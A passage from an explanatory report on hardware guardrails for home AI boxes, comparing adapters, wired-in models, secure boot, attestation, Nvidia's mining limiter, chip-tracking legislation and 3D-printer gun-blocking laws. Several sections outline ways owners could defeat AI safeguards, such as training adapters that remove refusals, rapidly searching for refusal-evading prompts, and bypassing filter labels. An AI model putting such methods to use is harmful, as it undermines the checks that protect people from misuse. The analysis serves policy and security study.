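An adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds something to their result. Take one layer of the model, where *W* is the fixed table of weights and *x* is the list of numbers coming in. Without an adapter the chip calculates *Wx*. A LoRA, the kind of adapter Taalas supports, adds two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

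output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. The narrow side of *A* and *B* is typically set to 16, which gives the adapter 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights for that layer, less than 1% as many. The adapter has the same effect as changing *W* to *W* + *BA*. A clinic could use it to teach the model its house style, but an owner could also use it to weaken refusals, so making the base weights permanent does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing.

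*AI baked into silicon* identifies the writable memory as a weak point. It argues that hacking this memory to remove guardrails would be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, but possible for someone with enough resources, and that the method would then spread. It would be harder only if the vendor has locked the memory. Taalas advertises adapters as a feature, and if a box accepts any adapter, its owner doesn't need to hack the memory. One person could train an adapter that removes the refusals and publish it for everyone with the same chip.

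A vendor would have to choose which adapters the chip accepts:

| Adapters accepted | Can the owner train refusals away? | Can a clinic add its house style? | Can the vendor correct a flaw in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Only through the prompt | No |
| Any | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the owner installs the correction |
| Only those with the vendor's signature | Only by defeating the signature check | Only if the vendor signs its adapter | Partly, if the owner installs the correction |

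The last option looks best for a vendor that wants lasting guardrails and some way to repair them. SRAM loses its contents when powered off, so the box must reload the adapter at each start. The chip could check the adapter's signature then, but the guardrail would be only as strong as that check. The clinic would also need the vendor's approval to train the model on its own letters, and might have to send the vendor an adapter made from confidential material.

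### Prompts, filters and other computers

The owner of a chip that accepts no adapters still writes the prompts, and people regularly find wordings that get past a model's refusals. A cloud provider that notices such a wording can retrain the model or suspend the account, but on a wired chip the wording would keep working for as long as the chip does. It would probably also work on every other chip with the same model.

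The HC1's speed makes such wordings easier to find by trial and error. If a typical refusal is 100 tokens long, the chip can produce 170 per second, or about 600,000 an hour, with no provider monitoring the attempts.

A vendor could respond by wiring a filter model next to the main one. Several filters released in 2026 have 4 billion weights or fewer, so one could share a 20-billion-weight chip with a 16-billion-weight main model. At 17,000 tokens per second, a filter would take less than 0.02 seconds to write 300 tokens of reasoning, compared with at least two seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard on a DGX Spark.

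However, if the chip passes the answer and the filter's label to ordinary software on the box, the owner can install software that ignores the label. To restrain the owner, the circuit would have to hold back every answer until the filter had cleared it, and the filter's policy would have to be permanent. Such a chip seems possible to build, but neither Taalas's launch announcement nor AMD's August statement describes one.

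An owner can also run a different model on another computer. The wired chip restrains a determined owner only while its model is clearly better than anything that person could download. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. If that gap holds, even a chip with a leading closed model would lose its advantage quickly, and some of the four months would pass while the factory made the chips.

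A small model is already good enough for some kinds of misuse. *AI baked into silicon* considers it unlikely that a small, cheap chip could meaningfully help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but raises concerns about disinformation. It describes someone buying a few thousand cheap devices, removing their guardrails and using them like a data centre. With a chip as fast as the HC1, a single device might be enough. At 50 tokens per post, it could write 340 posts a second, or 29 million a day. Finding enough accounts to publish them would be harder, and no guardrail on the chip would affect that.

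### What permanence costs

If a vendor discovers after the sale that its model gives dangerous advice about medicines, it cannot correct the base weights. A signed adapter might fix the problem for owners who install it. Otherwise, the vendor has to replace the chip. Taalas's head of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. A large developer could therefore afford to have a corrected chip made, but someone would still have to pay to replace the chips already in people's homes.

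Mistakes in a wired-in filter would last too, because a parent could not edit its policy. A household with four false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, would get about 7,300 over five years.

*AI baked into silicon* concludes that a company must thoroughly test a model's safety before etching it into millions of chips, and acknowledges that today's tests are far from comprehensive. Testers would have to anticipate several years of attacks, including wordings that nobody has thought of yet. A developer that publishes weights faces much the same problem, but can offer owners a better version as a free download.

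The model also becomes outdated because its built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training. A coding assistant wired into a chip would gradually fall behind the software it is supposed to help with. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* points out that Taalas on its own had to pick a model and hope it would still matter when the chips arrived.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on how often new models come out. The Next Platform argues that major releases are getting further apart and that people grow attached to the model they have. *AI baked into silicon* says a new frontier model comes out about every six months, and predicts that manufacturers will welcome this because an outdated model gives people a reason to buy a new device. The faster pace fits recent releases better, since GPT-5.5 came out only eight months after GPT-5. That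 is a strong reason not to wire the only model into a general-purpose home box that costs thousands of dollars. A device with one narrow job, such as a blood pressure monitor that discusses its readings, has less need for a newer model, but if its model gave bad medical advice, every unit sold would keep giving it.

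## Hardware locks on consumer devices

Nobody sells a home box built around a chip like the Taalas HC1 yet, but companies have put locks into consumer hardware for years. In 2021 Nvidia tried to stop owners of a graphics card from using it at full speed for one purpose, and the lock failed within weeks. Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, runs only approved software, and nobody publicly broke its hardware defences for more than twelve years. The results differed largely because the two locks had to check different things.

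### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Graphics cards were scarce in early 2021, partly because people were using them to *mine* the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners ran one calculation repeatedly, and the Ethereum network paid them in new coins. Miners and resellers bought new cards so quickly that other customers often had to buy second-hand at inflated prices, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*. Nvidia's RTX 3060, released that February, had a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum but did not affect games.

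Nvidia presented the RTX 3060's mining limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. The company also had a commercial reason for the limiter, since it sold a separate line of cards for miners, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* points out.

On 18 February Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo wrote that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". A driver is the program a computer uses to control its graphics card, and owners can replace it. Del Rizzo said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's *firmware* (software stored on the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

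About a month later, Nvidia published a driver that switched the limiter off. The company said a developer version had accidentally included code meant for internal use, and it withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. The driver did not lift the limit in every set-up, particularly those with many cards, but PC Gamer judged in *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* that it had made the limit on the RTX 3060 almost irrelevant.

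A handshake can block a driver that an outsider has altered, but Nvidia itself released this one. The vendor of a home AI box could make the same mistake by releasing a single test version of its software with the guardrails off. Some chips guard against this by using a version counter that only goes up to reject older software. That helps only on boxes that have already installed a newer version, and an owner who likes the faulty one has a strong reason not to update.

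In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a revised limiter, called Lite Hash Rate, on more of its cards. This one lasted longer. Miners first found ways to recover about 70% of a card's full speed. In 2022, after about a year, the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it on at least one model, the RTX 3080 Ti. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives the card's new speed as 117 million calculations per second, up from between 85 and 88 million. Results on other cards were mixed, and some programs that claimed to unlock cards contained malware.

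The limiter ended that autumn. After Ethereum switched to a system that does not reward mining, users reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer slowed mining on their cards. One user measured 112 million calculations per second on an RTX 3080 Ti with ordinary mining software. Digital Trends could not tell whether Nvidia had dropped an obsolete feature or wanted to make its unsold cards more attractive.

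The revised limiter may still have left more cards for gamers for a year, since a card that mines at three quarters of its speed earns a miner less, though none of these reports measures how many. A mining limit is useful if it makes a card worse value during a shortage, but a guardrail against dangerous uses of AI would have to last as long as the box is capable of them. One published method for removing the guardrail could be enough to defeat it on every box.

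### Why a chip cannot easily recognise a forbidden task

A graphics processor receives instructions to add, multiply and move numbers. The instructions don't indicate what they are for, so a limiter has to infer their purpose from a pattern. Ethereum mining was fairly easy to detect because a miner runs the same calculation continuously for days. But programmers can write the same calculation in many ways, and each may produce a different pattern. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no test can determine, for every possible program, what the program computes. A limiter only has to recognize enough mining programs to make mining unprofitable, though. If its designers define the pattern too broadly, it will also slow other work, such as physics simulations.

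With AI the problem is much harder, because harmless and harmful requests use the same arithmetic. Suppose the owner of a home box asks it to write to a customer about an overdue invoice, and then asks it to write to the same customer pretending to be her bank. For both letters, each layer of the model multiplies a fixed table of weights by a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A tiny layer might have the weights 2 and 1 in its first row and 0 and 3 in its second:

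Invoice letter, input (1, 2): 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 0×1 + 3×2 = 6

Fake bank letter, input (2, 1): 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 and 0×2 + 3×1 = 3

The computation for each letter takes four multiplications and two additions, in the same order. A real dense model with 27 billion weights does about 54 billion operations per token for either letter. Only the numbers differ, and nobody can tell from the numbers 5 and 3 whether a letter is fraudulent.

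To tell the letters apart, the box needs a filter model, which would make as many mistakes in hardware as it does in software.

A chip might be able to detect whether it is training a model or using one to answer questions. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering, and it changes the weights. A vendor might use these differences to block fine-tuning on a home box, so that owners could not use it to train away a model's refusals. The block would also stop a clinic from fine-tuning the model to write in its house style. A determined owner could still retrain the model on a rented computer and copy the result back, unless the box checked which models it was running.

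### How the Xbox One checks its software

The Xbox One makes that kind of check. It does not try to work out what a program does, only whether Microsoft has approved it. The check begins with secure boot, the start-up process that also protects the iPhone's operating system. In outline, secure boot works like this:

1. When the owner presses the power button, the processor runs the *boot ROM*, a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip.
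2. The boot ROM loads the next program and checks the vendor's signature on it. If the signature is wrong, the device stops.
3. That program checks the operating system in the same way before starting it.
4. The operating system checks each game or app that the owner opens.

The signature depends on a number that only the vendor knows. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the vendor first calculates a *hash* of the program, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Call the hash *h*. The vendor uses its secret number *d* to calculate the signature *s*, and the device uses two public numbers, *e* and *n*, to check it:

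signing: *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

checking: *s*^*e* mod *n* should equal *h*

As a small example, suppose the public numbers are *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, the vendor's secret number is *d* = 7, and a program's hash is 4. The vendor's signature is 4⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. The device calculates 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and starts the program because the result matches the hash. If someone alters the program so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the device does not start the program. A real *n* has hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out *d* from the public numbers. An owner can't find *d* by taking the device apart either, because it never leaves the vendor.

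Other keys have to be inside the device. A vendor can encrypt its software so that only a secret key in the processor can decrypt it. Someone who removes and copies the drive then gets unreadable data. The vendor of a home AI box could protect a closed model's weights this way.

Microsoft's Xbox One went over 12 years without a public method for breaking its hardware defences, though someone may have broken them in private. A hardware attack had broken the previous model, the Xbox 360. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reports that the security engineer Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk how the Xbox team had improved on earlier consoles. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a physical attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, which TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

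The attack works only on the original 2013 console. The later Xbox One S and X are unaffected, according to The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026). Microsoft cannot fix the original consoles with an update, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* considers the attack too impractical for widespread use. The lock probably still restrains nearly all owners of these consoles, years after Microsoft began selling the next generation.

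### What the owner gives up

This lock prevents the owner of an Xbox One from running anything Microsoft has not signed. Microsoft has loosened the restriction since 2016 with a developer mode, which lets people run their own apps within limits the company sets. Most customers bought the console for games, so they lost little.

A home AI box with the same lock would run only the models, filters and agents that its vendor had approved. A family that wants a homework helper might accept that, much as it accepts an iPhone. Buyers of a DGX Spark or a Ryzen AI Halo mostly would not, because they want to try new models the week they come out and write their own programs. It is also hard to let owners write programs while blocking unapproved models, because a language model is a file of numbers plus a fairly short program that multiplies them, and a box that runs its owner's code can run one. The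 vendor could reserve the fast graphics processor for approved models and leave the owner's programs to the slower main processor, but developers buy these boxes for the graphics processor.

As with a wired chip, the owner could also get around the lock by running another model on a different computer.

### Attestation: checking a box from a distance

A vendor can also let owners change the software and withhold something from boxes that have changed. For this it needs *attestation*, a signed statement from a chip that tells a distant party what software the device is running. Suppose a vendor wants to send the weights of a closed model only to boxes that still have their original filter. It could proceed as follows:

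1. At the factory, the chip receives a secret signing key of its own. The vendor keeps the matching public key.
2. Each time the box starts, the chip keeps a running record of the software. Before a program runs, the chip replaces the record with a hash of the old record joined to the new program's fingerprint. Software can add to this record but cannot erase or rewrite it.
3. The box asks the vendor's server for the weights, and the server replies with a random number.
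4. The chip signs the record together with the random number and sends both back.
5. The server checks the signature, compares the record with its list of approved versions, and makes sure that the random number is the one it just sent. Otherwise an owner could save a good answer and send it again after changing the software.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the encrypted weights and a key to decrypt them, in a form that only this chip can open, and only while its record stays the same.

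The record for three programs with the fingerprints *a*, *b* and *c* would be

hash(hash(hash(0, *a*), *b*), *c*)

If the owner removes the filter *b* or swaps it for a milder one, the result is a completely different number, and the server does not send the weights. The owner can still use the box with any other model. The vendor could apply the same rule to updates, so that altered boxes keep working but gradually become outdated.

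This suits a general-purpose home box better than a console's lock does, because the owner keeps control of the machine and loses only what the vendor supplies. It can also help the owner. For example, a clinic could have its box attest to the clinic's own server every morning to check whether an intruder had changed the software overnight.

Attestation can show which software a box is running, but not whether that software has flaws. A box running the spring 2026 version of NemoClaw could have passed every check despite containing the flaws that Nvidia fixed in August. Attestation also wouldn't catch the filter's mistakes or prompts that get around the model's refusals.

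The vendor also has to decide what happens when the box goes offline. If the key never expires, the vendor checks the box once and can't monitor it afterwards. If the key expires after, say, 30 days, the box has to contact the vendor every month or lose its best model. This would give the vendor some of a cloud provider's power to cut off customers, and people who bought the box to be independent of such a company would get less independence than they expected.

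### When the owner is the attacker

All of this depends on the chip keeping its keys secret from an owner who has physical access to it. An owner who extracted the signing key could alter the box and still send the vendor a signed statement that falsely described its state.

Chip makers do not always promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel's server processors include *trusted execution environments*, protected areas that are supposed to keep data secret even from whoever runs the computer. In 2025 two groups of researchers published physical attacks on this protection in an older generation of the chips, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended one of the attacks to newer chips. In its notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), Intel acknowledged the work but said it did not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

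That position is defensible in a data centre, where guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the hardware. In a home, the person to restrain is the owner, who has the hardware, tools and unlimited time. Intel's notice concerns server chips, so it does not show that anyone can break a particular home AI box. It does mean that a vendor cannot assume a protection designed for data centres will hold against the owner.

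Protecting weights is also harder than protecting a console. Breaking into an Xbox One opens only that console, and the next person has to repeat a difficult attack on their own. But if someone gets a model's decrypted weights out of one box, they can publish the file for everybody else to run on an ordinary computer. The Xbox One's twelve years therefore make this kind of hardware look safer for weights than it is.

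Some security experts want hardware built specifically to protect AI models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), then held a workshop to rank what AI security needs most. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", hardware that would protect a model's weights against theft or misuse, ranked eighth in importance, and wider use of trusted execution environments and similar techniques ranked fourth. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services and could profit from the agenda.

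The ranking shows that people in the field want such a module, not that they have one that works. The agenda is mainly about protecting leading AI companies from thieves and hostile states. A home version would have to be cheap enough for a consumer product, resist an owner who can work on it undisturbed, and keep the weights inside while the model runs. For a model with 120 billion 4-bit weights, the sealed part would need at least 60 GB of costly memory. Unlike a chip with the model wired in, the module would let the vendor replace a faulty model.

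### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Some policymakers want chips that can be checked on, or even switched off, remotely. Nvidia objected in an August 2025 post, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its AI chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

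Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so anyone who stole access to the switch could do enormous damage. Good security relies on several layers, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. It also argues that no secret backdoor can be safe, because attackers look for the same weaknesses that the backdoor's designers use.

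Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government keep a way to decrypt them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and the government's access damaged users' trust. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software under the user's control.

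The case against a secret switch that can disable machines remotely is strong. If a vendor could turn off every home AI box it had sold, an attacker might eventually do the same, and customers would have good reason to buy from someone else. The case against other kinds of control is weaker. Secure boot needs no remote operator, and attestation can work with the owner's full knowledge. Nvidia itself built a mining limiter into its cards that owners were not supposed to be able to remove. The limiter was not a kill switch, since it was public and could not shut a card down, but it shows that Nvidia has been willing to limit what customers do with their cards. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells to customers abroad who would worry about American control of their hardware.

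### The case for controls and the Chip Security Act

The main argument for building controls into chips is that they would help prevent smuggling. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have trouble finding out where a chip ends up after a legal sale to another country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says export authorities face a dilemma: broad restrictions push foreign customers toward Chinese chips, but approving more sales lets smugglers divert more of them. The group argues that the US could export more chips and lose fewer to smuggling if it had a reliable way to verify their location.

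One method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 km per second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Dividing by 2 accounts for the round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, since otherwise a different chip closer to the server could reply for it. Like attestation, the method therefore depends on the key staying secret. It reveals the chip's rough location, but not which model is running or what anyone is asking it.

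The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind on exported AI chips. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it for a vote by the full House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to Legis1.

The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him that chip tracking was feasible. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

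On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as part of the bill. The measure was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

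Even if it passes, it will probably not affect home AI boxes. The most detailed guide to its scope is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version that a Michigan congressman offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June. The final wording may differ.

| What the June version provides | What it would mean for a home AI box |
|---|---|
| The requirements apply to chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries | A box in an American home is outside them |
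| They do not have to cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres | Most boxes sold abroad are probably outside them too |
| Officials do not have to require kill switches or anything else that hinders a chip's functions | The law would not make vendors build in a way to stop a box |
| The checks are for illegal diversion | They would not cover refusals, filters or the choice of model |

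The June version does not require a check inside the chip. Officials could instead choose inspections at the buyer's premises, or periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls these statements attestations, though people make them rather than chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be "periodic", so a buyer who knows the date could move smuggled chips beforehand. Rehman also notes that the March version gives officials a year to introduce the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger requirements might take about four years.

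Under the June version, officials would have to study how easily someone could tamper with each security method and estimate the cost of defeating it at scale. Vendors of home AI boxes could use these figures too, even outside the context of exports, because a lock that costs $10,000 to break on each box offers different protection from one that stops working on all boxes once somebody breaks it.

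Nvidia's objections apply to any product that contains its chips, and its post mentions game consoles. The federal proposals are aimed at data-centre chips, so for now vendors of home AI boxes decide for themselves whether to lock them. State lawmakers have shown more interest in home machines, including 3D printers in New York and California.

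## New York and California: blocking technology in 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require guardrails to stop 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs, from making guns. The laws don't cover home AI boxes, but they are the closest existing attempt to make vendors limit what owners can do with a general-purpose machine that hobbyists keep at home. About a third of US states already restrict home-made guns, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), but the new laws target the equipment instead of the people who use it.

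### What the final texts require

New York's law took effect on 27 May as part of the state budget (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 2047 on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

Both laws bar a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the design and found that it would not produce a gun. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also requires printers to block major gun components, unfinished frames (the housings that hold the firing mechanism) and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. It applies to machines that carve objects out of a block of material as well.

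Neither legislature decided how the check should work. New York gives that job to a working group of experts in printing, AI, firearms and consumer safety, which three state bodies had to convene by 25 August 2026. The group has a year to recommend standards. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to issue rules, and a ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year later. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban starts in May 2029:

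25 August 2026 + 12 months + 9 months + 12 months = 25 May 2029

California is waiting for ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards, to publish one for gun-blocking technology. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking for the standard by July 2027 and then check every quarter. If the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue rules, which may differ from ASTM's. The sales ban starts one year after the rules are issued. It would therefore start within three years of the department finding such a standard, which means by July 2030 if the department finds one in July 2027.

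| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the printer must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames, major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who writes the standard | A working group, then a state agency | ASTM, then a state agency |
| If the technology proves unfeasible | No rules until the working group decides that it is feasible | The state can stop checking if ASTM has no standard by 1 July 2029 |
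| Penalties for sellers | Court orders, repayment, private lawsuits, and $5,000 per item for gun businesses | None stated |
| Owner who disables the block | No offence | No offence |
| Main exemption | Gunsmiths with state and federal licences | Printers used only to make props for entertainment |

The $5,000 penalty in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) may not apply to an ordinary printer shop. It applies to a "gun industry member", which New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) defines as a business dealing in guns, ammunition, accessories, gun parts or digital gun designs. The definition does not mention printers. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the shop's sales and make it return the money. California's AB 2047 makes the sale unlawful but sets no penalty, though government lawyers may be able to sue under the state's general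 law on unfair business practices.

People can keep the printers they already own, but both texts are broad enough to cover someone who sells an old printer second-hand after the bans start. A June version of AB 2047 exempted such sales. The signed version instead leaves any exceptions to the Department of Justice.

An owner who disables the block commits no offence under either law. This includes a hobbyist who replaces the printer's software to get smoother prints, even if the new software has no gun detector. Making a gun with the printer can still be a crime. In New York, making an untraceable gun without a licence is a felony. The 2026 law extends that offence to frames and major components, and makes it a misdemeanor, with some exceptions, to give digital gun designs to people without the right licences.

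### How California's bill lost its force

AB 2047 was much stricter when the State Assembly passed it in May. California State Assembly's *AB 2047* (2026) summarises the 18 May version, which differs from the signed law on nearly every important point of enforcement.

| | Version of 18 May | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Written by the state by early 2028 | Depends on ASTM |
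| Start of the sales ban | 1 March 2029 | One year after the state's rules, if it issues any |
| Proof that a printer complies | A signed declaration for each model, and a public list of models | The state may ask makers to certify their own printers |
| Penalty for sellers | Up to $25,000 per violation | None stated |
| Disabling the block | A misdemeanor if the person intends to make guns | No offence |
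| Printers sold only to certain engineering industries | Exempt | Covered |

An earlier version of AB 2047 made it an offence to disable the block, which set the bill apart from proposals in Washington and Colorado, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Senators removed the offence on 17 August, when they rewrote the bill around ASTM. The 17 August version also had no sales ban, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The ban returned on 28 August, three days before the Assembly approved the final text by 60 votes to 18.

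ASTM had no relevant standard when Fabbaloo published *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) on 21 August. In the article, Kerry Stevenson speculates that senators knew the technology would not work but left the decision to ASTM because they did not want to vote against a gun-control bill. The senators may instead have doubted whether the technology could be built, which would be a good reason to ask engineers before banning printers that lack it.

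### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A design file usually describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and converts them into movement commands, which the printer's firmware carries out. Under the May version of AB 2047, either the firmware could check the commands as they arrived, or the printer could accept commands only from one approved slicer that had already checked the shape. The second option is probably easier, because the firmware would have to work out the object's shape from commands that describe the nozzle's path.

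In either place, the detector needs something to compare the design with. New York authorises a library of known gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and requires safeguards against leaks. The simplest comparison uses a hash, as secure boot does. It detects exact copies with little computation and almost no false alarms, but misses any modified file. The May version therefore required detectors to recognise modified copies too.

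To do that, a detector has to measure the shape. One well-known method picks many random pairs of points on the surface and records how far apart they are. The mix of short, medium and long distances stays the same however someone turns the object. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, where the last column adds up the differences from the library part:

| Design | Short | Medium | Long | Difference |
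|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden part in the library | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Slightly altered copy | 22% | 47% | 31% | 6 |
| Harmless bracket | 24% | 48% | 28% | 8 |
| Heavily altered copy | 28% | 44% | 28% | 16 |

If the detector blocks everything with a difference of 7 or less, it catches the slightly altered copy and lets the bracket through, but misses the heavily altered copy. Raising the limit to 16 catches both copies but also blocks the bracket. Real detectors take many more measurements and separate shapes better, but their designers still have to choose a limit.

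Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-search technology, told the Associated Press that geometric search is mature and ready for this job. Physna stands to gain from the laws, but the claim is plausible for finding similar parts in a catalogue. Deciding whether someone should be allowed to print a part is harder. Stevenson asks how a detector could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a working gun from a replica. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, also warns that a detector could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components.

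Even a rare mistake would affect many people. The Association of 3D Printing estimates that there are over 3 million printers worldwide. If each made 100 prints a year and a detector wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000:

3,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 300,000 harmless prints blocked per year

The May version of the bill required the state to set acceptable rates for false alarms and missed guns. The signed law leaves both rates to whoever writes the standard.

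Many hobby printers run open-source firmware, so owners can remove a check built into it. A manufacturer could lock the firmware with secure boot, but owners would lose some of the freedom to repair and improve their machines, which is part of the hobby. People also build their own printers from separately bought motors, rails and circuit boards. Both laws ban the sale of printers without blocking technology, and that ban doesn't cover building a printer at home for personal use.

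### Whether a weak block is worth having

Supporters argue that printed guns have no serial numbers, so police cannot trace them, and that people who would fail a background check can make them at home. Police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to the federal government in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News. The US Department of Justice report with these figures does not give the number that came from 3D printers. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) cites a finding by Everytown, a gun-control group sponsoring the bill, that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but it does not give the number recovered in 2020.

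Individual cases show the problem more clearly. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes how authorities recovered two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Police say the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024 was probably 3D-printed. The bill's author cited a seizure of three printers and 167 guns in Santa Rosa, but this is weaker evidence for the law because someone had removed the serial numbers from 150 of the guns. A printed gun normally has no serial number to remove, so most of those guns probably came from factories.

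The strongest argument for the laws is that they could stop casual misuse. A teenager who buys a printer and downloads a popular design may give up if the printer blocks it. The May version reflected this limited aim, since it did not require the controls to reliably stop a technically skilled user. In *Printing Violence*, Everytown treats detection as one of several measures. It also asks online platforms to moderate gun designs better, and schools and libraries to restrict their own printers. A school is a promising place for a detector because pupils do not control the printer's software.

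Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, said the association supports the legislation in both states but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter designs or print them elsewhere, and stricter detectors to block more harmless objects. Gun-rights campaigners also say the technology won't work, and NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) cites 3D-printing professionals who say it does not exist and cannot be built.

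The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed both laws. In June it said that printing unlicensed guns was rare, impractical and already illegal, and that California's bill threatened privacy, free speech and consumer rights. The privacy risk depends on where files are checked. Stevenson expects printers to send every file to an outside service, which could expose a company's unreleased products. A detector on the printer or the owner's computer would avoid that, but it would need regular updates and a copy of the library in some protected form.

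EFF's *The Dangers of California's Legislation to Censor 3D Printing* (2026) draws on experience with digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films, music and software. Laws that punish people for breaking these locks also discourage repair and security research. California removed this problem when it dropped the offence of disabling the blocking technology. EFF's point about competition still applies, because compliance would take up a larger share of a small manufacturer's time and money than a large one's. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) reports that New York lawmakers also dropped a requirement that buyers collect printers in person, which would have been hardest on people in rural areas.

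A weak block could still be worth having if it stops some teenagers and rarely bothers anyone else. Nobody has yet measured either effect in ordinary use, so New York and California were right to require a finding of feasibility before any sales ban.

### Why banknotes were easier

Copiers and image software have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed that a colour copier would not copy a euro note. He traced this to a pattern of small rings printed on the note, which he named the EURion constellation. Many other currencies use it too. In 2004 Adobe confirmed that its image editor Photoshop contained software to detect banknotes. A group of central banks had developed the software and supplied it to manufacturers, who adopted it voluntarily.

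Central banks had a great advantage over New York's working group because they design the notes that machines must recognise. They can print the same marks on every new note, and those marks hardly ever appear on anything else people print or copy. Gun designers have no reason to add a mark that would help a printer block their designs, so a detector has to rely on the shape itself.

It also helped that a few large companies made most colour copiers and professional image software, so the central banks could reach much of the market by persuading them. The companies lost few customers by adding the detector, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to copy money at full size and quality. Even so, the detector mainly stops casual copying. Developers of free, open-source image editors don't have to include it, and users could remove it if they did.

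### What a law on home AI boxes could copy

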